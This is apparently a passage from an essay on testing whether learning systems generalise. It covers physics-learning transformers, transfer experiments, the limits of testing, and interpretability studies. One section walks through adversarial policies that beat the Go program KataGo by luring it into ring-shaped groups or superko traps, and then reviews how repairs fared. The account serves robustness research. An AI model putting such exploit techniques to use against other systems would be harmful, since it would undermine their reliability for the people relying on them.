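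This comparison shows that the program can find the right law when the predictions are good, but not that the network had five laws of its own. If the network's predictions were just poor, the program would still return whichever formula fit each sample best. The formulas are good evidence that the network wasn't using Newton's law, but weak evidence about what it used instead.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so no learner could work out the mass, and therefore the force, from positions alone. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test system in the retraining data. The masses don't change along an orbit, so a learner that uses Newton's law can calculate all the other forces from one known force. For example, if the force is 8 units at distance 1, it must be 2 units at distance 2. They also trained a new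 network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's motion. It still did poorly on the probe, and the formula for its predicted forces was again wrong.

### A reply from Liu and colleagues

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to details of the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. Training began with random numbers for each token, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001 and far from bin 6,000.

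Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned the layout of space only roughly. When they reconstructed a circular orbit from the network's values for the tokens, they got four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that can't recover distances accurately will have trouble with a force that depends on distance.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem but lets small errors build up, because each predicted position becomes an input for the next prediction. The predicted planet may then fall into the sun or fly off. This may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the network less sensitive to its own errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than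 bins.

What the network learned then depended on its context, the number of earlier positions it could use. Newton's laws require only two. Without the sun, a planet would repeat its last step in a straight line. With the sun, its acceleration a bends the path, so over a short time Δt,

r(next) ≈ r(now) + [r(now) − r(before)] + a(Δt)²

In the units Liu and colleagues used, a planet at distance 1 accelerates at 1, and each step takes 0.2. The sun's pull therefore moves the planet's next position by about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04. A network that sees only two positions has to work out this shift, while one that sees 100 can find the ellipse that passes through them and continue along it.

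To find out which method each network used, the researchers checked how well a weighted sum of its internal values could reproduce the force or the dimensions of the ellipse. The table gives approximate R² values.

| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Both networks could predict orbits, so good predictions didn't reveal which solution a network had. The network with the long context had smaller errors, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. It is the better choice for a tester who wants only accurate orbits. The network with the short context might do better if something unusual happened, such as a collision that moved a planet onto a new ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would handle unfamiliar situations better.

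Their results make it harder to blame transformers in general for the failure that Vafa and colleagues found, because the same type of network can learn to represent forces when given different inputs and context. But limiting the context to two positions uses some knowledge of the answer, since we know Newton's laws need no more than that. A scientist looking for an unknown law might not know how much of the past to include.

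They also write that the correct law is "impossible to learn" without such biases, which is stronger than their evidence. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, they measured how the error in a network's map of space depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33

By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. More data therefore partly substitutes for a better choice of inputs, although the improvement slowed at large amounts of data.

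The two papers measure different things. The internal values show that the force is available in the short-context network, but not that the network would use it to learn a new task. Vafa and colleagues also varied the masses of the simulated suns, whereas Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position. The best way to settle the matter would be to retrain the short-context network on the small tasks that the original network failed.

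### Levers and a door

In the experiments so far, someone else chose the learners' lesson or retraining set. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied learners who had to find the new information themselves. A simulated room has seven levers and a door. In each attempt, the learner pushes two levers and then tries the door. Three combinations open it, and the learner has 30 attempts to find all three.

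The combinations follow one of two patterns. In some rooms, one lever unlocks three others, and any of those three will then release the door. In other rooms, any of three levers unlocks the same fourth lever, which releases the door. The next room has the same pattern with the levers in different places. A learner who knows the pattern still doesn't know which lever to push first, but the search should be shorter.

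Xiang and colleagues tested four language models, using text descriptions of the room, and compared them with 80 people from an earlier experiment. The table shows the average number of attempts with and without experience of a similar room.

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

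Only the people and Gemini improved by a statistically significant amount. People found their first combination after 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. None of the models found its first combination significantly sooner, but once Gemini had one, it needed only 1.13 more attempts on average to find the second (the minimum is one), compared with 3.30 without the earlier room. DeepSeek also found its second combination after 5.6 attempts instead of 7.5.

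Xiang and colleagues conclude that models can use the pattern only after they have matched it to something in the new room, while people use it from the start, and they call this a qualitative difference. The comparison has two weaknesses. The people had explored the earlier rooms themselves, whereas the models only read a list of the combinations that had worked, so some of the people's improvement may have come from practice with the levers. Gemini also had less room to improve, because without any help it found its first combination in 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than people needed with experience.

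Gemini's result is still clear evidence of transfer, which a test that stopped at the first combination would have missed. Like Harlow's monkeys, Gemini needed some information from the new problem before its earlier experience helped.

### A next task that needs something else

A learner may also do badly on the next task because that task calls for different knowledge. Tan Jerome and Wang (2026), in *Edge Accuracy Is Not Enough*, studied hydrogen leaks in a simulated underground car park with 15 gas sensors. Predicting how gas will spread is a forward problem, from cause to effect, while locating a leak from the sensor readings is an inverse problem, from effect to cause.

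Engineers can often simulate the forward problem more easily than they can collect examples for the inverse one. So it would be useful if a network could learn from forward prediction which sensors and places are related, and then use those relations to find leaks. Tan Jerome and Wang tested this on 180 simulated leaks and 180 simulated sounds in a room. The table gives the average error in locating the source.

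| Method | Leak (metres) | Sound (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Relations learned while locating sources | 5.21 | 0.95 |
| Relations taken from physics | 8.96 | 1.61 |
| Relations learned from forward prediction | 11.26 | 2.86 |
| No relations supplied | 14.57 | 4.35 |

When the network used relations learned from forward prediction, its error was 116% higher for leaks and 201% higher for sounds than when it learned the relations while locating sources. A lack of training data doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Tan Jerome and Wang increased the number of training leaks from 10 to 180, the error with the forward relations fell by only 0.5%, compared with 16.6% for the best method.

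The two problems may need different relations between sensors. If two sensors hang side by side, readings from either one predict the other's next reading very well. But the second sensor adds little to the first for locating a leak, and one on the far side of the car park may be more useful. A network could therefore learn everything that forward prediction requires and still be poorly prepared to find leaks. Its failure to find them would then be weak evidence that it had taken a shortcut on forward prediction.

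The forward relations still gave better results than no relations, which looks like partial transfer. However, the network without relations also lacked the attention mechanism that the other three used to combine sensor readings, so some of the difference may come from its simpler design.

Tan Jerome and Wang also propose a way to predict whether relations will transfer. A tester trains a small network on part of the data for the new task and measures how much its relations overlap with the ones she wants to reuse. For leaks, the forward relations overlapped with those of the best network by about 6%, and the relations from physics by about 31%. But when they built relations from correlations between readings, the overlap was nearly 100% and the error rose to 18.61 metres, worse than with no relations. Those relations linked almost everything to everything, so they overlapped with the best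 network's without identifying which links were useful.

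## Why every case cannot be tested

All the tests so far used a small number of cases to judge how a learner would do on many others. A tester who tried every case would not need this inference, because a shortcut gives a wrong answer somewhere and she would find it. This is practical for some problems, such as noughts and crosses. There are only 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the board with Xs, Os and blanks, and a computer can quickly check a program's move in every one that can occur. Most problems have many more cases than this.

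### Counting the cases

Suppose a program adds two whole numbers, each 32 binary digits long. Each number has 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion, so the number of pairs is

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

Testing every case at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A million computers sharing the work could finish in about five hours. But adding a third number multiplies the cases by 4.3 billion, and the same computers would then need 2.5 million years.

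This count assumes that the answer depends only on the numbers supplied. If a solver has a memory, its response can also depend on earlier inputs, so the tester has to try sequences. A calculator with 16 keys has only 16 inputs, but there are 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, ways to press 20 keys in a row. Trying them all at a billion a second would take 38 million years, and the tests would still miss a fault that appears only at the 21st press.

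In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Under a rule called positional superko, a player may not place a stone that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. So a move that wins after one series of moves may be illegal after another, even if both produce the same position. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) therefore treats a position and its history as a single case.

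### Rare differences and the rule of three

Since testers can't try everything, they often take a random sample. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer to a fraction q of all cases. One random case fails to expose it with probability 1 − q, and n independent cases all fail to expose it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So a shortcut that is wrong once in a thousand cases has a 37% chance of getting full marks on a thousand tests.

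The same formula shows how much a perfect score is worth. To find the failure rate at which n tests in a row would succeed only 5% of the time, we solve

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05  
n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a solver with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. The 95% is not the probability that this solver's rate is lower, which also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.

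A thousand correct answers from a solver suggest that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. Someone who uses it a million times could still get about 3,000 wrong answers.

The rule also requires the tests to be a random sample of the cases that matter. Small sums can't distinguish addition from quus, which matches addition until either number reaches 57 and then gives 5, but one random pair of 32-bit numbers would almost certainly reveal the difference. Random pairs are nearly useless, though, for detecting a program that adds correctly except on one pair. A trillion random tests would have about a one in 18 million chance of including that pair.

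### A billion hours without a failure

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft control software. If such a program must fail less than once in a billion hours, then by the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

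Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement, at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that only just met it would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

One possible way to reduce testing is to keep removing faults, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

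Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is only about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

However, different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When programs are more reliable, testing can't easily show whether their failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures, even though they would be hundreds of times more common than if the versions failed independently.

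The argument is weaker for systems that rarely receive an input. If a program responds once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. They add that this doesn't help with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case.

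### What no general procedure can decide

A tester can often read a particular program and work out, without sampling, whether it always agrees with the intended solution, but no procedure can do this for every program.

For any program P and its input, we can write a second program, Q, that takes a whole number n, runs P on that input for n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise. A third program, Z, always returns 0. Q and Z compute the same function exactly when P never finishes. A procedure that could determine whether any two given programs compute the same function could therefore determine whether any given program finishes on a given input.

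Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. If such a procedure existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would finish when given its own text. D then runs forever if the program would finish and stops if it wouldn't. When given its own text, D would have to stop if it runs forever and run forever if it stops. That is impossible, so the procedure can't exist.

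Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of the function a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Adding correctly is one such property. Suppose program G adds correctly. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then does whatever G does. The new program adds correctly if P finishes and never answers if P doesn't, so a general test for correct addition would also solve Turing's problem.

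The same idea limits how well anyone can choose test cases. William Howden called a set of tests reliable for a program if passing all of them guarantees that the program is right on every input. A finite reliable set always exists, because any set is reliable for a correct program, and a single case that the program gets wrong is enough for a faulty one. But Howden proved in 1976 that no procedure can construct such a set for every program. If one could, we could use it to choose numbers on which to compare Q with Z, run Q on each of them, and learn whether P ever finishes.

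John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked in 1975 what a rule for choosing tests must be like for a pass to prove a program correct. They answered that the rule must be reliable and valid. It is reliable if all the test sets it allows produce the same result, and valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one of those sets reveals it. (Howden applies "reliable" to a set of tests rather than to the rule.) Suppose a program should double a number but squares it instead. It is right for 0 and 2 and wrong for all other whole numbers. A rule that allows only 0 and 2 is reliable but not valid, since the program always passes. A rule that allows any numbers is valid but not reliable. A rule that requires at least one number other than 0 and 2 is both, but we can see that only because we already know the mistake.

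These theorems concern programs that may receive infinitely many different inputs or run forever. Any program that has a finite number of possible inputs and always finishes can be checked by trying every input, though time is again the obstacle. Tests can also prove more when the tester knows something about how the program works.

### Cases that nobody can list or check

Before taking a random sample, a tester needs a description of the cases to sample from, and nobody can list every future use of a solver. Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure put the error rate on familiar cases below 0.1%, but 5% of future cases turn out to be of a kind that nobody thought to include. If the solver gets all of those wrong, its overall error rate could be

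0.95 × 0.1% + 5% ≈ 5.1%

Publishing a test can also make it less informative, because people may practise on it and a language model's training text may include it. If a model can solve half the cases of some kind and has memorised the answers to 40% of a published test, it should score 70% on that test (40% plus half of the remaining 60%) but only 50% on new cases. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes, such as the river crossings that had no solution.

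Sometimes the tester knows which cases matter but can't check the answers. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor distinguishes three situations. In one, a program predicts how a person would answer a question after a short time to think. Testers can't check every prediction, but they can check any particular one by asking the person. They can therefore keep checking random predictions while the program is in use and correct it when it goes wrong.

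If people want predictions of what the person would conclude after ten weeks of thought, but can check only up to two weeks, they have to rely on transfer from short periods to long ones. A thousand correct two-week predictions put the error rate at two weeks below about 0.3%, but they don't limit the error rate at ten weeks. Taylor doesn't consider this hopeless, because the two tasks are analogous. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubts that learning algorithms will reliably generalize to cases where nobody can tell whether they are right.

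In Taylor's remaining situation, the behaviour that matters isn't analogous to anything testers can check. Her example is an AI system that has to make as many paperclips as possible, using a learned concept of a paperclip. Its designers can check whether the concept correctly predicts what pictures of paperclips look like, but they can't easily check whether it would still pick out real paperclips when the system plans factories using new technology. She thinks learning human values has the same difficulty, because a model might predict what people do without identifying what they value.

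### Superhuman Go programs and the ring

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so even a program that has played many millions of games has encountered almost none of them. KataGo, which learned mainly by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using it since 2019.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched far enough ahead to be much stronger than the best human players. Even amateurs could beat the adversary.

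A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

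KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave a rough explanation in a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. To judge whether a group is safe, the network may do something like following its stones in every direction and counting the empty points beside them. On a ring this would never end, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and judge the group much safer than it is. Wu estimated that such a method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training on those games does little to correct it. He had already noticed that other Go programs misjudged rings, but nobody had trained a program to produce rings.

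If the method fails in one position in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand positions has a 37% chance of missing the fault. An opponent who knows about the fault can trigger it in almost every game, so a low error rate in ordinary games doesn't protect against this. The rule of three doesn't apply when someone chooses the cases to make the method fail.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it started to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in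 case KataGo's network design was at fault. The table shows how the repaired programs did against adversaries trained to beat them. All of these adversaries used rings.

| Repair | Search steps per move | Games the adversary won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| More such positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
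| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The first three repairs helped. Training against a particular adversary was usually enough to beat it, and finding a new one often took more work. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Training on one kind of ring did not transfer well to others, although Tseng and colleagues report that people find the variations about equally easy to defend against.

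In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains why there are so many variations. For example, the group may have a large internal space, a small one or none, and the stones inside the ring may be safe, doomed or undecided. His questions with two or three possible answers alone allow up to 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 864 combinations, though some answers can't occur together. That count excludes the size of the ring and the number of empty points around each group. Wu thinks an adversary probably finds one or two weaknesses and has no reason to look for the rest.

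Another adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 search steps without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where superko stopped KataGo from recapturing. Wu writes that the kind of superko rule makes no difference in nearly all positions, and that similar arrangements of stones are often harmless because the moves came in a different order. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. A tester who showed KataGo only the stones, without the moves that led to them, could have missed this fault.

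These results don't cover versions of KataGo released after May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites attacks on KataGo as evidence that self-trained programs have flaws. It examines programs that instead prove whether a group can survive in one position. Such a proof covers every reply that could affect the result, but only from that position.

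### Block's lookup table

Even if a tester could try every case, she might not learn what she wanted to know. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed everything a judge could type in that time and chosen a sensible reply for each point in each conversation. The machine just looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply. It would pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block argued that it has no more intelligence than a toaster and that any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers.

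Nobody could build this machine. If a judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ final entries, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Some critics reply that a long, sensible conversation is still excellent evidence of intelligence, since no real machine could produce one from a table. Block could accept this, because his claim was about what intelligence is. If two machines could give the same answers to everything when only one of them was intelligent, intelligence is not just the capacity to give those answers.

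If a tester only wants sensible replies for an hour, a machine that looks them up in the table is good enough. But to find out whether a machine works out its replies, the tester needs to know something besides the replies, such as that the machine is much too small to contain the table.

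## What knowledge of the solver adds to a finite test

Knowing that a machine has little memory can rule out a lookup table. If its memory is small enough, a short list of tests can also show that it will respond correctly to every sequence of inputs, however long.

### Machines with little memory

A toy has a red button and a blue one. It should beep at every third press of the red button, and pressing the blue button should reset the count to zero. The toy only has to remember whether the count is zero, one or two. Computer scientists call such a device a finite-state machine, and this one has three states, one for each count.

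A tester picks up a toy from the production line, knowing only that it has at most three states. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that if two machines with m and n states ever respond differently to the same inputs, they do so within m + n − 1 inputs. For two three-state toys that means five presses, and the number of sequences of one to five presses is

2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62

If the toy beeps exactly when it should in all 62 sequences, it always will. For example, a three-state toy that ignores the blue button fails on red, blue, red, red because it beeps one press too early. The tester must be able to switch the toy off and on so that every sequence begins with the count at zero.

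Five presses are enough because the two toys have six states in all. We can put all six in one group, then split it by how the states respond to one press, then to sequences of two presses, and so on. If two states respond alike to every sequence of four presses but differently to some sequence of five, the first press of that sequence takes them to two states that respond alike to every sequence of three presses but differently to some sequence of four. The same reasoning applies at other lengths, so once adding a press produces no new split, adding more won't either. Six states can split at most five times before each is alone.

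Without the limit on states, no finite list of tests would be enough. If the longest sequence on the list has 100 presses, a toy that also counts its presses can behave perfectly for 100 presses and then fall silent. It needs more than 100 states to count that far, so the limit excludes it.

In 1978 Tsun Chow published a method that needs far fewer tests because it uses the design of the intended machine. The tester brings the toy to each state, tries each button there, and then identifies the state the toy has reached, which for this toy takes two presses of the red button.

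| Count | First red press | Second red press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silent | Silent |
| 1 | Silent | Beep |
| 2 | Beep | Silent |

Four sequences of red (R) and blue (B) presses are enough: RRRRR, BRR, RBRR and RRBRR. In the first, the toy should beep only at the third press. If it does, it has three states that respond differently, the most it can have, and the third press returns it to a count of zero. The other sequences test whether blue returns it to zero from each of the three states.

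If the toy might have a fourth state, Chow's method needs eight sequences, and each further state doubles that number. A manufacturer who knows that the toy has two bits of memory can rule out more than four states. A limit on memory is useful only if it is very tight, because even one byte allows 256 states, for which the method would need about 6 × 10⁷⁶ sequences.

### Formulas of low degree

The earlier program squares a number when it should double it. A tester who knows that it computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, such as x² or 3x + 1, can expose the error by testing any three different numbers. The program's formula minus 2x is also a polynomial of degree at most 2, and such a polynomial is zero at no more than two points unless it is zero everywhere.

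With several variables, a polynomial can be zero at infinitely many points. For example, xy is zero whenever x is. But these points are still rare in a precise sense, which Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, Jack Schwartz, and Richard Zippel discovered independently in the late 1970s. If a polynomial has degree d and isn't zero everywhere, and we choose each variable at random from a set S of numbers, then

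P(the polynomial is zero) ≤ d / |S|

where |S| is how many numbers the set contains. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9, for instance, xy is zero for 19 of the 100 pairs, just under the limit of 2/10.

This makes it easy to compare formulas that would be tedious to multiply out. The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₂₀ + y₂₀) has over a million terms when expanded, but computing its value for given numbers takes only 20 additions and 19 multiplications. Suppose a program should compute this product, and we know that it computes some polynomial of degree at most 20. We choose a value for each of the 40 variables at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000,000. If the program's polynomial is wrong, the probability that it still gives the right answer is at most 20 in 1,000,000, or one in 50,000. If we test it twice with independently chosen values, the probability that both answers are right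 is at most one in 2.5 billion.

Two tests can show far more here than the rule of three allows for an unrestricted program, because different polynomials of low degree disagree on nearly all inputs. The program that adds correctly except on one pair of numbers is therefore not a polynomial of low degree.

Kripke's quus function, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, is not a polynomial. If someone has correctly added every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and we know that she computes a polynomial of degree at most 56, then she must be computing x + y, because any other such polynomial agrees with addition on at most 56/57 of those pairs. Kripke's sceptic would ask how we know that she computes a polynomial, and we can't learn that from her answers.

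### Checking answers against each other

Some tests need no restriction on how a program calculates, but they prove less. Consider a program that should multiply by 7, with numbers that go back to 0 after 999,999 like the mileage counter of a car. Writing f(x) for its answer to x, a correct program satisfies

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed testing such programs by choosing x and y at random and checking the equation. The tester doesn't need to know any right answers. If the equation fails for a small enough fraction ε of pairs, the program must agree with multiplication by some fixed number on all but at most 2ε of its inputs. After 300 checks without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that ε is below 1%, so the program agrees with such a multiplication on at least 98% of inputs.

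A program that passes the test may still multiply by the wrong number, since one that always multiplies by 8 passes every check. A program that is wrong for only one input will almost certainly pass too. The test can show that a program is close to a multiplication, but not that it is exactly one.

However, Blum and his colleagues showed how to get reliable answers from a program that is wrong on a few inputs. To find 7 × 12, the user picks a random number r and uses the program to calculate f(12 + r) − f(r). Both inputs are random, so if the program is wrong on at most 2% of inputs, both outputs are right at least 96% of the time. Repeating this with other values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The tester can find f(1) in the same way, which shows whether the program multiplies by 7 or by 8. This assumes that the program always gives the same output for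 the same input. A program whose output depends on earlier inputs could pass the checks and then change its behaviour.

In the late 1990s Tsong Yueh Chen and his colleagues gave the name metamorphic testing to a broader use of such relations. It can test a route planner when nobody knows the shortest route. Closing a road should never make the shortest route shorter, and on foot the distance from A to B should equal the distance from B to A. A planner that breaks either rule is faulty, but a planner could satisfy both and still be wrong, for example by adding a kilometre to every answer. Rotating a Go board shouldn't change a program's estimate of who is winning. KataGo could pass this test and still misjudge the rings that beat it, if it misjudged them equally in every orientation.

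### Faults that need few conditions

Another useful restriction is on how many conditions must coincide to cause a fault. Suppose a program has three settings, each off (0) or on (1). There are eight combinations, but these four include every combination of any two settings:

000, 011, 101, 110

If every fault depends on at most two settings, running the program with these four combinations will trigger any fault there is. Without that restriction, they would miss a fault that appears only when all three settings are on. Testers call such a list a covering array. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten settings have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests can cover every combination of values for any three settings.

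Richard Kuhn and his colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology checked whether real faults are this simple. They examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a server and a NASA database, and found none that needed more than six conditions at once. In the NASA database, 93% of the failures needed at most two conditions, and 98% needed at most three.

These were faults in conventional programs, and a trained network can fail in more complicated ways. The ring of stones that KataGo misjudges requires many stones in the right places, so a list of positions that covered every combination of three stones would be unlikely to include such a ring.

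### Two ways to add on a clock

Someone testing a trained network seldom starts with a useful restriction. Knowing that the network is finite helps little, because one that carries just 100 sixteen-bit numbers from each input to the next could have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states.

Looking inside the solver might supply a better way to restrict the cases that need testing. There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far too many to test. But if an adding program worked column by column, as children do on paper, each column would involve only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. There would be 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases for each column and at most 4,000 for all 20. To test a network this way, a tester would first have to show that it uses a carry and nothing else from the other columns.

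Researchers have worked out in some detail how trained networks do one simple kind of addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that add whole numbers from 0 to 58 and go back to 0 after 58, as a clock goes back to 1 after 12. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so the answers are easy to check, but the researchers wanted to know how the networks reached them.

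After training, the networks represented each number as a point on a circle. On a clock face, one way to add 10 and 3 is to add their angles, 300° and 90°. The total, 390°, is a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

The other way is to find the midpoint between the two points. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the clock. For example, the midpoint for 12 and 1 lies at 15°, and the midpoint for 10 and 3 lies at the same angle but closer to the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line, or which thin slice around a line, contains the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because of the slices.

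Unlike the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints so close to the centre that it is hard to identify the line that gives the sum.

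The two algorithms also give different scores to the possible answers. A network chooses the answer c with the highest score, and if w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a + b are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))  
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the extra factor makes the Pizza score small when a and b are nearly opposite, whatever their sum.

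Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each item in the input affects the others, and another with constant attention. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Its accuracy also fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference, as we would expect from the Clock algorithm. Clock requires multiplying values, which ordinary attention can do, whereas Pizza needs only absolute values.

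The constant-attention network made up for its weakness on nearly opposite numbers by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle weren't nearly opposite on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Someone who knew that a network used the Pizza algorithm would therefore know which cases to test most carefully.

Whether the networks use different algorithms depends partly on how abstractly we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number below 15 from its remainders on division by 3 and 5, so remainders of 2 and 3 identify 8. In the networks, each group of neurons gives more weight to answers at roughly regular intervals, and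 together the groups single out one answer. That description explains why both networks are right, but not why one has trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

### Swapping an internal value

Patterns in a network's scores are indirect evidence of how it works. An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm more directly by taking an internal value from one calculation, putting it into another and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

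Suppose we think a network adds two-digit numbers by using a carry. For 27 + 64, the units add to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If we run the network on 27 + 64 but replace its carry with the one from 18 + 11, it should answer 81. We would have no reason to expect that answer from a network that had memorised its sums. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of sums and count how often the network gives the predicted answer.

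Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, made similar swaps between whole tasks. They gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, five examples of a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", followed by a new word. They recorded the model's internal values for the examples and copied them into a prompt whose examples showed a different task, such as writing a word twice. When they did this at the eighth of the model's 28 layers, the model wrote the new word in capitals in 48 of 50 trials, instead of writing it twice.

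They then tried pairs of tasks that differed only in the form of the answer. The transplanted form never took over when one task required "CAT" and the other "CAT." with a full stop, or when one required "5" and the other "five". But it took over in 90% of trials when the tasks differed by a comma between two repeated words, and in 95% to 100% when one task labelled words positive or negative and the other good or bad.

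Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template for the form of the answer, not the abstract task. The failures are weak evidence for this. Both tasks in the first pair put a word in capitals, so a model that still writes "CAT." may or may not be using the transplanted values. The output shows only that the model kept the original full stop. The samples were also small, and the reported counts of task pairs add up to 57, although there were only 56 pairs.

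They also found that a simple classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which task the model was doing from its values at a single position. But replacing those values never switched the task, at any layer. So finding information in a network's values doesn't show that the network is using it at that point.

### Explanations that fit too easily

A network rarely keeps information such as a carry in a single neuron and may spread it over many, so researchers train a map that converts all the values in a layer into a new set of values. They swap one or more of the new values and convert the result back. The more flexible the map, the more easily it can produce the predicted answers by itself.

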